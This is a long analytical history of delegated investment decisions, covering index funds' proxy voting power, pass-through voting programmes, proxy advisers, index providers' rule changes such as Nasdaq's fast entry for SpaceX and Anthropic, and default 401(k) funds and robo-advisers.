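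Wholesalers price their trades against the best quotes on the exchanges, and those quotes may soon matter less. The SEC has proposed to rescind the order protection rule, as Basar reported in September in *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO* (2026). The commissioners voted unanimously for the proposal in June, arguing that the rule has made trading more expensive and complicated, according to CFi.CN's *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026). Citadel Securities objected that the change would save only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs. It also argued that brokers could more easily bypass the best public price, which would give traders less reason to post one. The objection is striking because Citadel Securities makes much of its money away from the exchanges, but the firm also warned that the change could favour platforms for tokenised shares, which might become its competitors.

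## 1976 to 2026: index funds and who votes the shares

Execution programs automated the trading, but fund managers still chose the shares. Index funds removed that choice too by holding the shares on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's market value. But shares also carry votes, and an index doesn't specify how to cast them. As savers moved into index funds, a few fund management firms came to control a large portion of the votes at almost every big American company.

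### The case for indexing

In 1974 the economist Paul Samuelson published "Challenge to Judgment", in which he asked professional investors for proof that they could reliably beat the market. He had seen none that convinced him, and suggested that some large foundation set up a fund to track the S&P 500, if only as a yardstick for its own stock-pickers. Wells Fargo had already started an index fund in 1971 with $6 million from Samsonite's pension fund. In 1976 John Bogle, the founder of Vanguard, offered one to ordinary savers, the First Index Investment Trust. Its underwriters hoped to raise $150 million but raised about $11 million.

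William Sharpe gave the argument its simplest form in 1991. Suppose all the shares in a market are worth 100. Index investors own 30, spread across every company, and active investors own the other 70. If the market returns 8%, the total gain is 8. Index investors get 8% of 30, which is 2.4, so active investors get the remaining 5.6, which is 8% of 70. One active investor can do better than 8% only if another does worse. If active investing costs 1% a year and indexing costs 0.05%, active investors as a group earn 7% after costs and index investors earn 7.95%, however skilled the active investors are.

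The argument has two gaps. First, as Lasse Pedersen pointed out in 2018, index investors have to trade when companies issue new shares or when the list changes, and active investors can profit from those trades. Second, the arithmetic applies to active investors as a group, and active funds are only part of that group. According to the *2026 Investment Company Fact Book*, published by the fund industry's trade association, the Investment Company Institute, active funds that invest in American shares held 11% of the American stock market at the end of 2025. Their managers could in principle beat the market every year at the expense of hedge funds, pension funds and individuals.

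*SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 79% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, and 67% did in the first half of 2026. According to *Measuring the Managers* (Indexology Blog, 2026), there were only three years out of 25 in which most of these funds beat the index. Both sets of figures come from S&P's index business, which earns fees from funds that track its indexes.

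Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) uses a more practical test, comparing active funds with real index funds after fees and counting any fund that closed as a failure. Over the ten years to June 2026, 25% of active funds survived and beat the average index fund of their type. Among funds that buy shares in large American companies, the figure was 13% overall, 22% for the cheapest fifth and 9% for the most expensive fifth. Active bond funds did better, at 45%. Counting every closure as a failure is a little harsh, but savers can't know in advance which funds will close.

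Small differences in fees add up over a working life. A saver who invests $10,000 for 30 years in shares that return 6% a year before fees ends up with about $56,600 at a fee of 0.05% and about $43,200 at a fee of 1%. The more expensive fund costs her $13,400, which is more than she invested. Its manager would have to beat the market by almost one percentage point a year to match the cheaper fund.

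The performance promise of index funds is better supported by evidence than most others in this history, partly because it is so modest. Savers have acted on it, and index funds' share of the assets in American long-term funds (all funds except money market funds) rose from 19% in 2010 to 52% at the end of 2025. By the summer of 2026 it was 53.7%, and 63.8% among funds that invest in American shares, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026).

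### The decision that nobody automated

A saver who buys an index fund hands over the choice of shares and the right to vote them. A published rule determines which shares the fund holds, although the firms that write such rules have considerable discretion. People at the fund management company decide how to vote the shares.

Shareholders elect a company's directors, approve mergers, give their opinion on executives' pay and vote on proposals from other shareholders. Most vote by proxy, instructing someone else to cast the vote at the meeting. When a fund holds the shares, the fund is the shareholder, not the saver, and its board normally lets the manager vote. The manager may get this power even if the contract doesn't mention it, because a general grant of discretion can imply the authority to vote, according to the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities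 of Investment Advisers*. In Grossman and Hart's example of the printing press, the owner kept any power the contract left out, but here that power can pass to the manager.

Most of the votes are routine. In the year to June 2025, shareholders of the 3,000 largest American companies considered 26,106 proposals, 98% of them from management. Funds voted with management on 92% of management's proposals. The Investment Company Institute reasonably attributes this to a lack of controversy, since 84% of these proposals were to elect unopposed directors or confirm the choice of auditor. Frequent agreement doesn't prove that funds are timid, just as rare overrides don't prove that a supervisor isn't reading the proposals.

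The votes occasionally decide something important. In 2021 a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board against management's wishes. It needed large investors' support to win, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each backed some of its candidates. An index fund has to keep a company's shares for as long as the company stays in the index, so it can't sell them when it is unhappy with the company, as an active manager can. Its main ways to influence the company are voting and talking to it.

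### How three firms came to cast a quarter of the votes

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the largest managers of index funds, and academics call them the Big Three. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) found that the three firms' average combined stake in S&P 500 companies rose from 5.2% in 1998 to 20.5% in 2017. Their share of the votes was higher, about 25% in 2018, because they vote nearly all their shares and many other shareholders don't vote.

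Indexing favours large firms. A $10 billion fund costs much less to run per dollar invested than a $100 million fund, so it can charge a lower fee. Many index funds are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose own shares trade on a stock exchange, and a large ETF is easier to buy and sell than a small one tracking the same index. If a small rival invents a new product, the big firms can quickly copy it. A small active manager can succeed by picking good shares, but funds that track the same index compete mostly on price and convenience.

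Bebchuk and Hirst extended the trend and projected that the three firms would cast about 34% of the votes at S&P 500 companies within a decade and about 41% within two. The growth since then looks slower. In a later article, *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*, they put the median stake at the end of 2021 at 21.9%, or 24.9% of the votes. The share of votes had therefore hardly moved in three years, whereas the projection needed it to rise by about 0.9 points a year. (The earlier figure is an average and the later one a median, so the comparison is rough.)

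Across all managers, index funds that invest in American shares held 17% of the American stock market at the end of 2021 and 19% at the end of 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute. The five largest fund firms managed 58% of fund assets in 2025, up from 35% in 2005. The Big Three could still reach 40% of the votes by the late 2030s, but only if their growth speeds up again.

### Whether the managers have reason to vote well

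Bebchuk and Hirst worry more that managers will neglect this power than that they will abuse it. Suppose a manager's index funds own $1 billion of one company's shares, and closer oversight would raise their value by 1%. The savers would gain $10 million, but at a fee of 0.05%, the manager would earn only an extra $5,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for much research. A rival fund that tracks the same index would get the same gain without doing any work, so the careful manager couldn't attract customers with better results.

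Bebchuk and Hirst also give reasons why fund managers may be too deferential to companies. Companies choose who runs their workplace pension plans, and may not hire a fund manager that votes against them. An investor that tries to influence who controls a company takes on extra legal duties. A fund manager that visibly uses its power may provoke a political backlash.

Other academics view index funds more favourably. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock replied in 2020 that the funds should be compared with other shareholders, most of whom have even less reason to study a ballot. A person with $1,000 of the same company's shares would gain $10 from the better oversight. Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued in 2019 that index funds compete with active funds for savers' money, so they have a reason to care how companies perform. Bebchuk and Hirst doubt that this gives index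 funds enough reason to pay for much oversight.

How much an index manager can justify spending on a vote depends on what it is deciding. BlackRock manages $8.79 trillion in index equity. If a general voting policy, such as one on how often directors must stand for election, made all those shares worth 0.1% more, clients would gain $8.8 billion and BlackRock would earn about $4.4 million a year at a fee of 0.05%. That could pay for a good team to write the policy, but not for a close study of every company. BlackRock says its stewardship team voted on 154,000 proposals at 16,500 meetings in 2025 and held 2,300 discussions with companies. So index managers probably do less at individual companies than their savers would want, as Bebchuk and Hirst argue. But taking away their votes would not obviously help, because the remaining shareholders may know even less.

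The managers say that critics exaggerate their power. Barbara Novick, then vice-chairman of BlackRock, said that the Big Three managed only 10% of the world's shares in 2017. Her colleague Matthew Mallow noted that index mutual funds and ETFs held only 17% of the American market at the end of 2018. Defenders add that the three firms often vote differently from one another and that few votes are close. Bebchuk and Hirst answer that worldwide holdings are a poor guide to holdings in American companies, that the three firms' votes are significantly correlated, and that directors try to avoid a visible protest even if it would fail. The critics have the better case on this point, because a company's directors can hardly ignore investors who cast a quarter of the votes.

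Mallow's figure also left out the shares that the same firms vote through their active funds. The law professor Dorothy Lund has warned against treating index funds and the Big Three as the same thing. A restriction on voting by index funds would apply to small index managers but miss the Big Three's active funds, while a restriction on voting by large managers would cover many shares that no index had selected.

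A separate dispute is over whether shared ownership weakens competition between companies. An investor that owns shares in every airline loses money if one airline cuts its fares to take passengers from another, so managers who answer to such investors may compete less hard. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that this "common ownership" had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data in 2022 and found no such effect. They concluded that the original result came from the airlines' market shares, which were part of the measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines. The airline evidence is too fragile to settle the dispute. Supporters of the idea say it is consistent with the complaint that index managers do too little, because investors can weaken competition simply by failing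 to push for it, without asking for higher fares.

### Whether savers can leave

A saver who dislikes how her fund votes can sell it, usually within a day. Leaving is much easier for her than it was for a lender that had built its business around one company's underwriting software. She may still face two obstacles that the law professor Caleb Griffin described to the Senate in 2022, a workplace plan that offers few funds and the tax on switching.

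Suppose a saver paid $20,000 for a fund that is now worth $60,000, and gains are taxed at 15%. If she sells, she owes $6,000 on her $40,000 gain, which leaves $54,000 to put into another fund. She would have paid tax eventually, so the cost of switching is the growth she loses by paying early. If both funds grow by 6% a year and she sells after another 20 years, she ends up with about $155,300 after tax instead of $166,600, a loss of nearly 7%.

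The tax doesn't apply inside American retirement accounts. Mutual funds in workplace plans and individual retirement accounts make up at least two-fifths of what American households hold in funds. But in a workplace plan the employer chooses the list of funds, which may include only one that tracks the S&P 500. Some workers never chose a fund because their employer enrolled them automatically. A worker who objects to the manager's votes may have to give up cheap indexing to switch managers.

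The larger problem is that a saver gains so little by leaving a fund over how it votes. Any improvement in the companies benefits all their shareholders, including those who stay in the old fund, and her own holding is too small to change a result. If she moves to a cheaper fund, by contrast, she keeps the whole saving herself. The threat of savers leaving therefore puts much more pressure on managers over fees than over voting, and the Investment Company Institute reports that fund fees have been falling for a long time.

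### Giving the votes back

Since 2022 the managers have offered another solution, which is to let savers choose how the fund votes their part of the shares. Usually, an investor picks a written policy from a menu, and the fund casts a proportionate part of its votes under that policy. If investors with 10% of a fund choose a policy that opposes a merger, the fund casts 10% of its votes against the merger.

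BlackRock first offered its voting programme to pension funds and other institutions. By June 2022, clients with $530 billion, about a quarter of eligible assets, were voting for themselves, according to Hinks (2022) in *BlackRock expands voting choice in response to investor demand*. BlackRock opened the programme to some individual investors in 2024. In June 2026, it counted $923 billion in the programme out of $3.96 trillion eligible, which was still about a quarter of eligible assets and only a tenth of all its index equity.

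Vanguard's programme is aimed at individuals, and fewer of its investors take part. Vanguard (2026) reported that participation rose from 82,000 investors with $9 billion in 2025 to 507,000 with $151 billion in 2026. Nearly 22 million investors are eligible, according to Vanguard's *Investor Choice*, so only about 2% of them, holding 4% of the eligible money, have chosen a policy. If an investor does nothing, the fund's own policy applies. Convenience seems to matter, as Vanguard (2025) expected participation to pass 10% among clients who held their funds directly with the company and could choose a policy in the account they already used.

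Many of the investors who do choose a voting policy still leave the decision to company boards or Vanguard. Weighted by assets, 38% of the selections in 2026 were to follow the recommendations of each company's board, and 28% were for Vanguard's policy, which those investors would have got anyway. Another 22% went to a policy from the adviser Egan-Jones that puts shareholder returns ahead of social aims, and 12% to an environmental and social policy from Glass Lewis. Only about $109 billion, less than 3% of the eligible assets, moved away from Vanguard's policy.

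Low take-up doesn't prove that savers are content. In an Ipsos survey for Vanguard, 85% of 914 investors said it was important for managers to consider their preferences (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*), but saying so takes less effort than choosing a voting policy. Not choosing may also be sensible, for the same reason that Aghion and Tirole's principal stops investigating when her own search adds little. Some savers don't make the choice even when their money is in the programme. Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors, covering more than a million workers, take part in Vanguard's programme, and the sponsor can pick the policy.

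An investor who chooses a voting policy also chooses a new delegate, because staff at Egan-Jones, Glass Lewis or Vanguard must use judgement to apply their written policies to a particular ballot. Only two of Vanguard's five options are mechanical. One copies the board's recommendations, and the other, mirror voting, copies the proportions in which other shareholders voted. An investor who picks either has automated the vote as well as the choice of shares.

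Vanguard has also divided its voting between two teams. One team, launched in 2026, votes the shares held by Vanguard's sector funds, quantitative funds and funds for particular types of American shares, according to Vanguard (2026). The two teams can disagree, which spreads the power a little, but the split gives savers no more say.

### Proxy advisers, politics and AI

Few investors can study thousands of ballots every year, so many buy research and recommendations from a proxy adviser. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate this business in the United States. A fund that follows an adviser's recommendations without checking them has passed the saver's vote on to another delegate. But Bebchuk and Hirst argue that ISS influences a smaller proportion of votes than the Big Three hold.

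Republican politicians have accused proxy advisers and the large fund managers of using other people's shares to promote environmental and social causes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to review their rules on the advisers. The following month Fortune (2026) reported that JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, had dropped ISS and Glass Lewis and would rely solely on an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ.

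That description overstates what JPMorgan has handed to a machine. The platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, according to Private Banker International. It now supplies the research and recommendations that outside advisers used to provide for votes at American companies, though Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* notes that JPMorgan might still use outside advice elsewhere. The portfolio managers keep the formal authority, but their effective control depends on how often they examine a recommendation and reject it, which is hard to do across thousands of ballots that mostly arrive in the same few months.

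Fund managers have also become less willing to oppose companies on contested subjects. Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals it considered at American companies in 2025, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). Weaker proposals could explain part of that, but fund managers also face political risk. In October 2026 the SEC decided not to charge the Big Three over the 2021 ExxonMobil vote but warned them about their status as passive investors, as Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*. An investor with more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure form only if it isn't trying to influence who controls the company. The Big Three own more than 5% of hundreds of companies, so losing that status would be expensive.

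Contested votes may soon become less common. Shareholders submitted 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that makes companies put qualifying proposals on the ballot. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine which proposals shareholders can vote on.

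### Permission not to vote

On 1 December 2026 the SEC told investment advisers that they don't have to vote at all. An adviser to an index fund can agree with its client to stay out of every vote, to always vote "abstain", or to vote only on certain matters, such as mergers. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule", according to Almazora.

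Index funds that stay out of a vote still affect the result. A meeting is valid only if enough shares take part, and a working paper cited by the SEC estimates that about 3% of meetings would fall short if index funds stayed away. Shares that abstain count toward that minimum, but where a merger needs a majority of all shares, abstaining has the same effect as voting against it.

Mirror voting avoids both difficulties but gives other shareholders' votes more weight. Suppose shareholders cast 100 votes, of which index funds cast 25 and the company's founder casts 15. If the index funds split their votes in the same proportions as the other 75, the founder's 15 count for 20% of the result instead of 15%. That would help a hostile hedge fund as much as a founder, and it might be better than having a manager vote without much thought. But it moves power from index managers to other large shareholders,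 not to the savers whose money bought the shares. A saver may have no part in the decision to give up the vote, because the adviser's client is the fund, and the fund's board can agree on her behalf.

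## 2018 to 2026: index providers and the power to choose what funds buy

Index fund managers vote the shares their funds hold, but another company usually chooses which shares those are. Index providers such as MSCI, S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell decide which companies are in an index and charge fund managers a fee to use it. Newspapers and stock exchanges created many of the older indexes to report how a market was doing, and nobody had to trade when the publisher replaced one company with another. A fund that tracks an index now has to buy shares in the new company and sell its shares in the old one, whatever its manager thinks of either.

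### How an index is made

An index provider first sets rules for which companies are eligible. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), a newly listed company must normally trade for 12 months before it can join the S&P 500. It must have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. At least 10% of its shares must be in free float, or available for ordinary investors to trade. Shares that founders, governments and other long-term holders keep don't count.

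The provider then gives each company a weight. In many large indexes,

weight = value of the company's free float ÷ value of all the members' free float.

If a company's share price doubles, its weight in the index rises, but the shares a fund already owns also rise in value, so the fund doesn't need to trade. It has to trade when the provider changes the list of companies, the number of shares it counts, or the rules.

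Providers make most changes at scheduled reviews. Every December, Nasdaq ranks the candidates for the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on its exchange. Under the methodology used since May, the top 75 companies get a place, and existing members have priority for the other 25 (Nasdaq, 2026). A member that has slipped to 110th since the last review can stay while a newcomer ranked 90th waits. This saves funds some trading but makes the list slightly less accurate.

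Some providers also leave room for judgement. A committee runs the S&P 500, and *Steering capital* (Petry, Fichtner and Heemskerk, 2019) describes how it made an exception for the insurer AIG. The rules required at least 50% of a company's shares to be in public hands (its free float), and the government's rescue of AIG in 2008 left the company below that threshold. The committee kept AIG in the index because it feared that removing it would make markets fall sharply again. S&P scrapped the requirement in 2019, and T-Mobile US, 63% owned by Deutsche Telekom, then joined the index. The legal scholar Adriana Robertson counted at least eight changes to the S&P 500's methodology between 2015 and 2018.

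### How a change of rule moves money

Suppose an index has three companies, and the funds that track it hold 90 in total. The founder of company C owns half the company and never sells. The index provider decides to weight companies by free float instead of total value.

| Company | Total value | Free float | Funds hold before | Funds hold after | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 45 | 50 | buy 5 |
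| B | 300 | 300 | 27 | 30 | buy 3 |
| C | 200 | 100 | 18 | 10 | sell 8 |

The funds have to sell 8% of the shares in C that anyone can trade, although nothing about C's business has changed.

MSCI, Dow Jones and FTSE made this change to their indexes in 2000. Petry and colleagues cite an estimate that it moved billions of dollars out of Japan and other Asian countries, while markets such as Britain gained. The change also gave companies everywhere a reason to reduce the stakes of founding families and governments.

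### Private authority

Petry and colleagues argue that index providers have acquired "private authority". Companies, investors and even states accept their decisions as legitimate and adjust to them, although no government appointed the providers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the fund manager has the formal authority to invest the money, and the provider has effective control over where it goes.

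On this account, index providers' authority comes more from their brands than from their skill. Any competent firm can calculate an index, and one of the 13 industry insiders whom Petry and colleagues interviewed compared the products to bottled water. But investors trust the familiar names, have years of results to compare with those indices, and can hedge with futures based on them. MSCI, S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell earned almost 80% of the industry's revenue in 2017, and MSCI's index business had an operating margin of over 60% in 2018.

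Companies plan around the lists too. In 2018 Unilever dropped a plan to move to a single headquarters in the Netherlands after investors revolted. The move would have taken it out of the FTSE 100, forcing funds that track the index to sell its shares. Many active managers would have felt pressure to sell too, because their clients judge them against the same index.

Index providers have limited freedom because they need fund managers to keep paying for their indexes. Scott Hirst and Kobi Kastiel have called them "reluctant regulators" that prefer to keep big companies in. After Snap proposed to sell shares without voting rights, institutional investors protested and the providers tightened their rules. FTSE Russell spoke of a "principled line in the sand", but it required only that public shareholders hold 5% of the votes, and the stricter rules exempted existing members such as Alphabet.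 The providers can move billions of dollars with one announcement, but they seem to stay close to what large fund managers will accept.

### MSCI and China

Providers have more discretion when they classify whole countries. MSCI sorts stock markets into "developed", "emerging" and "frontier" according to economic development, the size and liquidity of the market, and how easily foreigners can invest. Petry and colleagues found that most decisions depend on foreign investors' access, which MSCI reviews at least once a year using qualitative measures.

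In June 2017 MSCI decided to add A-shares, which are shares of mainland Chinese companies traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen, to its emerging markets indexes from 2018. Funds worth $1.8 trillion followed those indexes. MSCI phased the shares in by counting only a fraction of their value, and in early 2019 it announced it would quadruple that fraction to 20%. A company with a free float of $10 billion would then count as $2 billion instead of $500 million, and tracking funds would need four times as many of its shares. Analysts expected the inclusion to bring at least $80 billion into Chinese shares from index and active funds combined.

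People close to the process disagree about whether MSCI or the Chinese government had more influence over the other. One interviewee was amazed that a private organisation had got Chinese officials to accept things they would never otherwise have agreed to, mainly on access for foreign investors. Other observers suspected that the Chinese government had put pressure on MSCI, which hoped to expand its business in China. Both accounts could be true, and we can't tell from interviews how far China would have opened its market anyway.

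MSCI's leverage is easier to see in India. In February 2018 three Indian exchanges said they would stop supplying data for products traded abroad. MSCI called this anti-competitive and warned publicly that it could lead to a change in India's classification. The National Stock Exchange of India and the Singapore Exchange later worked on an arrangement to preserve foreigners' access.

### Whether choosing the list is investment advice

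In the United States, a firm that picks shares for a fund is normally an investment adviser. It must register with the SEC and has a fiduciary duty to put the fund's interests first. The SEC has not applied these rules to index providers. Mahoney and Robertson (2021), in *Advisers by Another Name*, argue that it should apply them to many index providers because, in practice, they pick the fund's shares. They cite research by David Easley and colleagues showing that supposedly passive funds can involve substantial discretion.

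Mahoney and Robertson's case is strongest for indexes that a provider designs for a single fund, often around a theme or a strategy for beating the market, because the provider is then doing an active manager's job for one client. The provider of a general index such as the S&P 500 sells the same list to everyone, and is more like a financial newspaper, which the law exempts. They would let these providers keep the exemption if they avoid conflicts of interest, such as trading in the shares they list or taking money from companies for covering them. They also want funds to disclose the licence fee, which a prospectus may bundle with other costs.

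They acknowledge that widespread abuses had not occurred by 2021. In 2022 the SEC asked the public whether index providers give investment advice, but the request for comment imposed no duties on the providers.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

In 2026 several very large private companies prepared to sell shares to the public, and index providers had to decide how soon index funds should buy them. Under Nasdaq's old rules, a new company had to trade for at least three full calendar months, then wait for the December review or for a member to drop out, before it could join the Nasdaq-100. Since 1 May, a new company can normally join after 15 trading days if its total value would rank among those of the index's top 40 members.

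SpaceX began trading on 12 June. Two weeks later, Reuters' *SpaceX set to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) reported that the company would join the index on 7 July. J.P. Morgan estimated that funds would have to buy about $4.3 billion of its shares, according to the Free Press Journal.

MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and that the company will join the index on 21 December. A fast entry normally takes fifteen trading days, which would have brought Anthropic in about ten days earlier, but the rule combines a fast entry with the annual review if the two fall close together. Under the old rules, Anthropic could not have joined before March 2027.

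The funds will need about $4.6 billion of Anthropic stock, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Faisal quotes in *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) gives the higher figure in its title. Either amount is less than 0.4% of Anthropic's $1.58 trillion market value. The funds will raise most of the money by selling shares in the other companies in the index.

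S&P Dow Jones Indices rejected similar exceptions. On 30 April it asked investors whether very large companies should be able to join the S&P 500 after six months instead of 12, without meeting a minimum free float or having made a profit. On 4 June it announced that it would keep its rules unchanged, because size alone did not justify an exception. Americans for Financial Reform's *S&P Holds the Line* (2026), a press release from a campaign group, welcomed the decision. So savers with Nasdaq-100 funds became part-owners of SpaceX in July and savers with S&P 500 funds did not, although neither group had made any decision about the company.

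### The providers' defence

Nasdaq and S&P both defend their decisions by pointing to public consultations, published rules and the need to represent the market.

Nasdaq's consultation ran from 2 to 27 February. In its summary of the responses, Nasdaq reports that asset managers and other professionals mostly supported fast entry. Several individual investors opposed it in nearly identical letters, warning that funds might have to buy unproven or overpriced shares before their price had settled. Nasdaq adopted fast entry despite these objections.

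The similar wording suggests an organised campaign, but the argument was reasonable. Nasdaq replied in an FAQ that heavy trading in such well-known companies should help their prices settle sooner. Anthropic's price had not settled after two weeks. It closed below $83 on 25 November and at $121.04 on 3 December.

Consultations can still change the outcome. Nasdaq softened another of its proposals after hearing from investors, and S&P dropped its exceptions for the S&P 500. But S&P says responses do not bind its committee. The fund managers who dominate consultations are also the providers' customers. They pay the licence fee, but their savers bear most of any loss on the shares.

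The published rules are precise enough for anyone to work out the day SpaceX would join. That makes it harder for a provider to quietly favour a company, though it also lets other traders buy before the funds do. The provider can still rewrite the rules. Nasdaq introduced a 10% minimum free float for the Nasdaq-100 in June 2024 and abolished it in May 2026.

Nasdaq has replaced the minimum with a cap, which counts a company as worth no more than three times its free float. Nasdaq calls this more conservative than the old rule. That is true for companies with a free float between 10% and a third, but the new rule is less conservative for companies below 10%, which the old rule excluded. Nasdaq gives the example of a company worth $1 trillion with a free float of 6%, or $60 billion. The index would count it as $180 billion, about 1% of the total, and funds with $600 billion would have to buy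 $6 billion of its shares. They would have to buy about $2 billion if the index weighted companies by free float, and none under the old rule.

Representing the market is the best of the three arguments. An index of the largest companies on Nasdaq is less accurate if it leaves out one worth $1.58 trillion. But "the market" can mean every large company or only those with a record of profits, and S&P Dow Jones Indices acted on both meanings on the same day. It refused to make exceptions for the S&P 500 but relaxed the free-float rule for its total-market indexes, so that very large new companies could enter those within weeks. Both choices are defensible, so the aim of representing the market did not determine either one.

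Nasdaq also had a commercial reason to prefer fast entry. It earns fees from companies listed on its exchange, and MarketWatch notes that the prospect of joining the Nasdaq-100 has persuaded some companies to move there. The S&P 500 accepts companies from either big American exchange, so S&P has no listings to gain. Mahoney and Robertson want regulators to watch this kind of conflict, but it can't explain all the rule changes. FTSE Russell and MSCI also relaxed their rules, according to the Irish Sun's *SpaceX added to Nasdaq 100, set for passive fund boost*, and MSCI does not belong to an exchange.

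The cost to savers has been small so far. AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the index. If funds had bought $4.3 billion of shares at the previous close, they would have lost about $300 million that day, or roughly $5 for a saver with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund. One day's fall doesn't show that the shares were a bad purchase. The larger risk is that several such companies enter at inflated prices within a short time.

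### Switching to another index

Savers had no vote on any of these rules. They could respond to a consultation, if they heard about it, or sell their shares in the fund, which could mean paying tax.

Their fund managers have more options, at least in principle. A manager can license an index from a cheaper provider, such as the German firm Solactive, or create its own. Petry and colleagues explain why neither option has ended the big providers' dominance. A fund that changes its index loses the track record that investors compare it with, and may lose the benefit of a large futures market. A manager that creates its own index has a conflict of interest, because it sets the standard for its own performance.

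A manager also needs a reason to switch indexes, and most of the professionals who answered Nasdaq's consultation wanted fast entry. Savers who disliked the rule therefore could not expect their fund managers to leave the index because of it.

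## 2006 to 2026: default funds and robo-advisers

Most of the savers who became part-owners of SpaceX had picked a Nasdaq-100 fund at some point, but many American workers have never picked a fund or even decided to save. Their employers enrolled them in a pension plan and put their money in a default fund, and they left it there.

In a 401(k) plan, the usual workplace pension in the United States, part of each pay cheque goes into an account that the worker owns and invests. Workers used to have to fill in a form to join. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged employers to enrol everyone who didn't object, and overrode state laws that required a worker's written consent to deductions from wages. Under the rules that followed in 2007, an employer is not liable for losses in a suitable default fund if it chooses and monitors the fund with care and tells workers how to leave. American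 trust law had offered similar protection in the 1990s to trustees who chose to delegate, but workers can now delegate simply by doing nothing.

Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026) covers 4.6 million accounts in plans whose records the company keeps. In 2006, 10% of its plans enrolled workers automatically. By the end of 2025, 61% did, and the share was 79% among plans with at least 1,000 members.

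The default is nearly always a target-date fund, designed for people retiring around a certain year, such as 2060. The fund holds shares and bonds, and moves from shares to bonds as that year approaches, following a schedule called a glide path. It might hold 90% in shares for a 30-year-old and 50% for a 65-year-old. In *Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto and Rossi (2020) call these funds the most primitive kind of robo-adviser, because they ignore everything about the investor except age. A nurse with a secure job and a salesman who lives on commission get the same portfolio if they were born in the same year. The employer chooses the fund manager, who sets the glide path.

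In 2005, 2% of the savers in Vanguard's plans had their whole account in a single target-date fund. In 2025, 61% did, and only 1% of those savers traded that year. Even in 2020, when share prices fell sharply in the spring, only 4% traded.

### How voluntary the default is

A worker can opt out of the plan or switch to another fund on its list, so she keeps formal authority. But 94% of eligible workers take part in Vanguard plans that enroll them automatically, compared with 64% in plans where workers have to sign up. If the two groups of plans are otherwise alike, about a third of participants in the automatic plans are there only because of the default.

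Staying in can also be sensible, because most employers contribute too. When Britain's minimum contribution rose from 2% of income to 8%, opt-outs did not rise significantly, but the employer's minimum rose from 1% to 3%, so workers who left gave up more.

Workers often override a default that reduces their next month's pay. Many plans raise each worker's contribution every year unless the worker objects. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaller than We Thought?* that only 43% of employees in 21 such plans accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third. Acceptance was higher in Vanguard's plans, at around 60%. But workers hardly ever override the default choice of fund, whose effects may take decades to show. The default therefore gives the fund manager the most control over the decisions that savers find hardest to judge.

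Savers may have stayed in the default fund because it was better than what they would have chosen. In 2005, 13% of the savers in Vanguard's plans held no shares at all, and 18% had more than a fifth of their account in their own employer's stock, so they could lose that money and their job together. By 2025 each figure was 2%.

The effect on how much people save is less impressive. Including employer contributions and counting workers who save nothing, workers save an average of 12.2% of pay in Vanguard's automatic plans and 7.5% in voluntary ones. But these are different employers, and those that enrol workers automatically may also be more generous. Choi and colleagues instead compared workers hired by the same nine firms in the year before and the year after the firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both. They estimated an average gain of 0.6% of income, compared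 with the 2.6% they would have found using the methods of earlier research. Workers who had to sign up themselves caught up over time, and many people changed jobs, lost employer contributions they had not yet earned the right to keep, and withdrew the rest. Nine firms is a small sample, but larger datasets also show workers catching up and cashing out.

Since 2025, Congress has required most 401(k) plans set up after 29 December 2022 to enrol workers automatically, under a law called SECURE 2.0. The employers who run those plans can no longer decide whether to have a default, but their workers can still opt out.

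### How a robo-adviser works

Robo-advisers offer a more personal version of the same service to people who seek it out. The client answers questions about her age and income, when she will need the money and how much risk she is willing to take. The program turns her answers into a score and places her in one of a few groups, and everyone in a group gets the same portfolio. It typically ignores other things that should affect her investments, such as a child who will soon start college.

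The provider decides how much each answer counts and where to draw the lines between groups. Brière and Bianchi (2022), in *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice*, studied a French service that scored clients from 1 to 10 and changed the recommended portfolio at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Clients just above one of these boundaries held about 5 percentage points more of their money in shares than nearly identical clients just below it, a large difference given that the average was about 16%.

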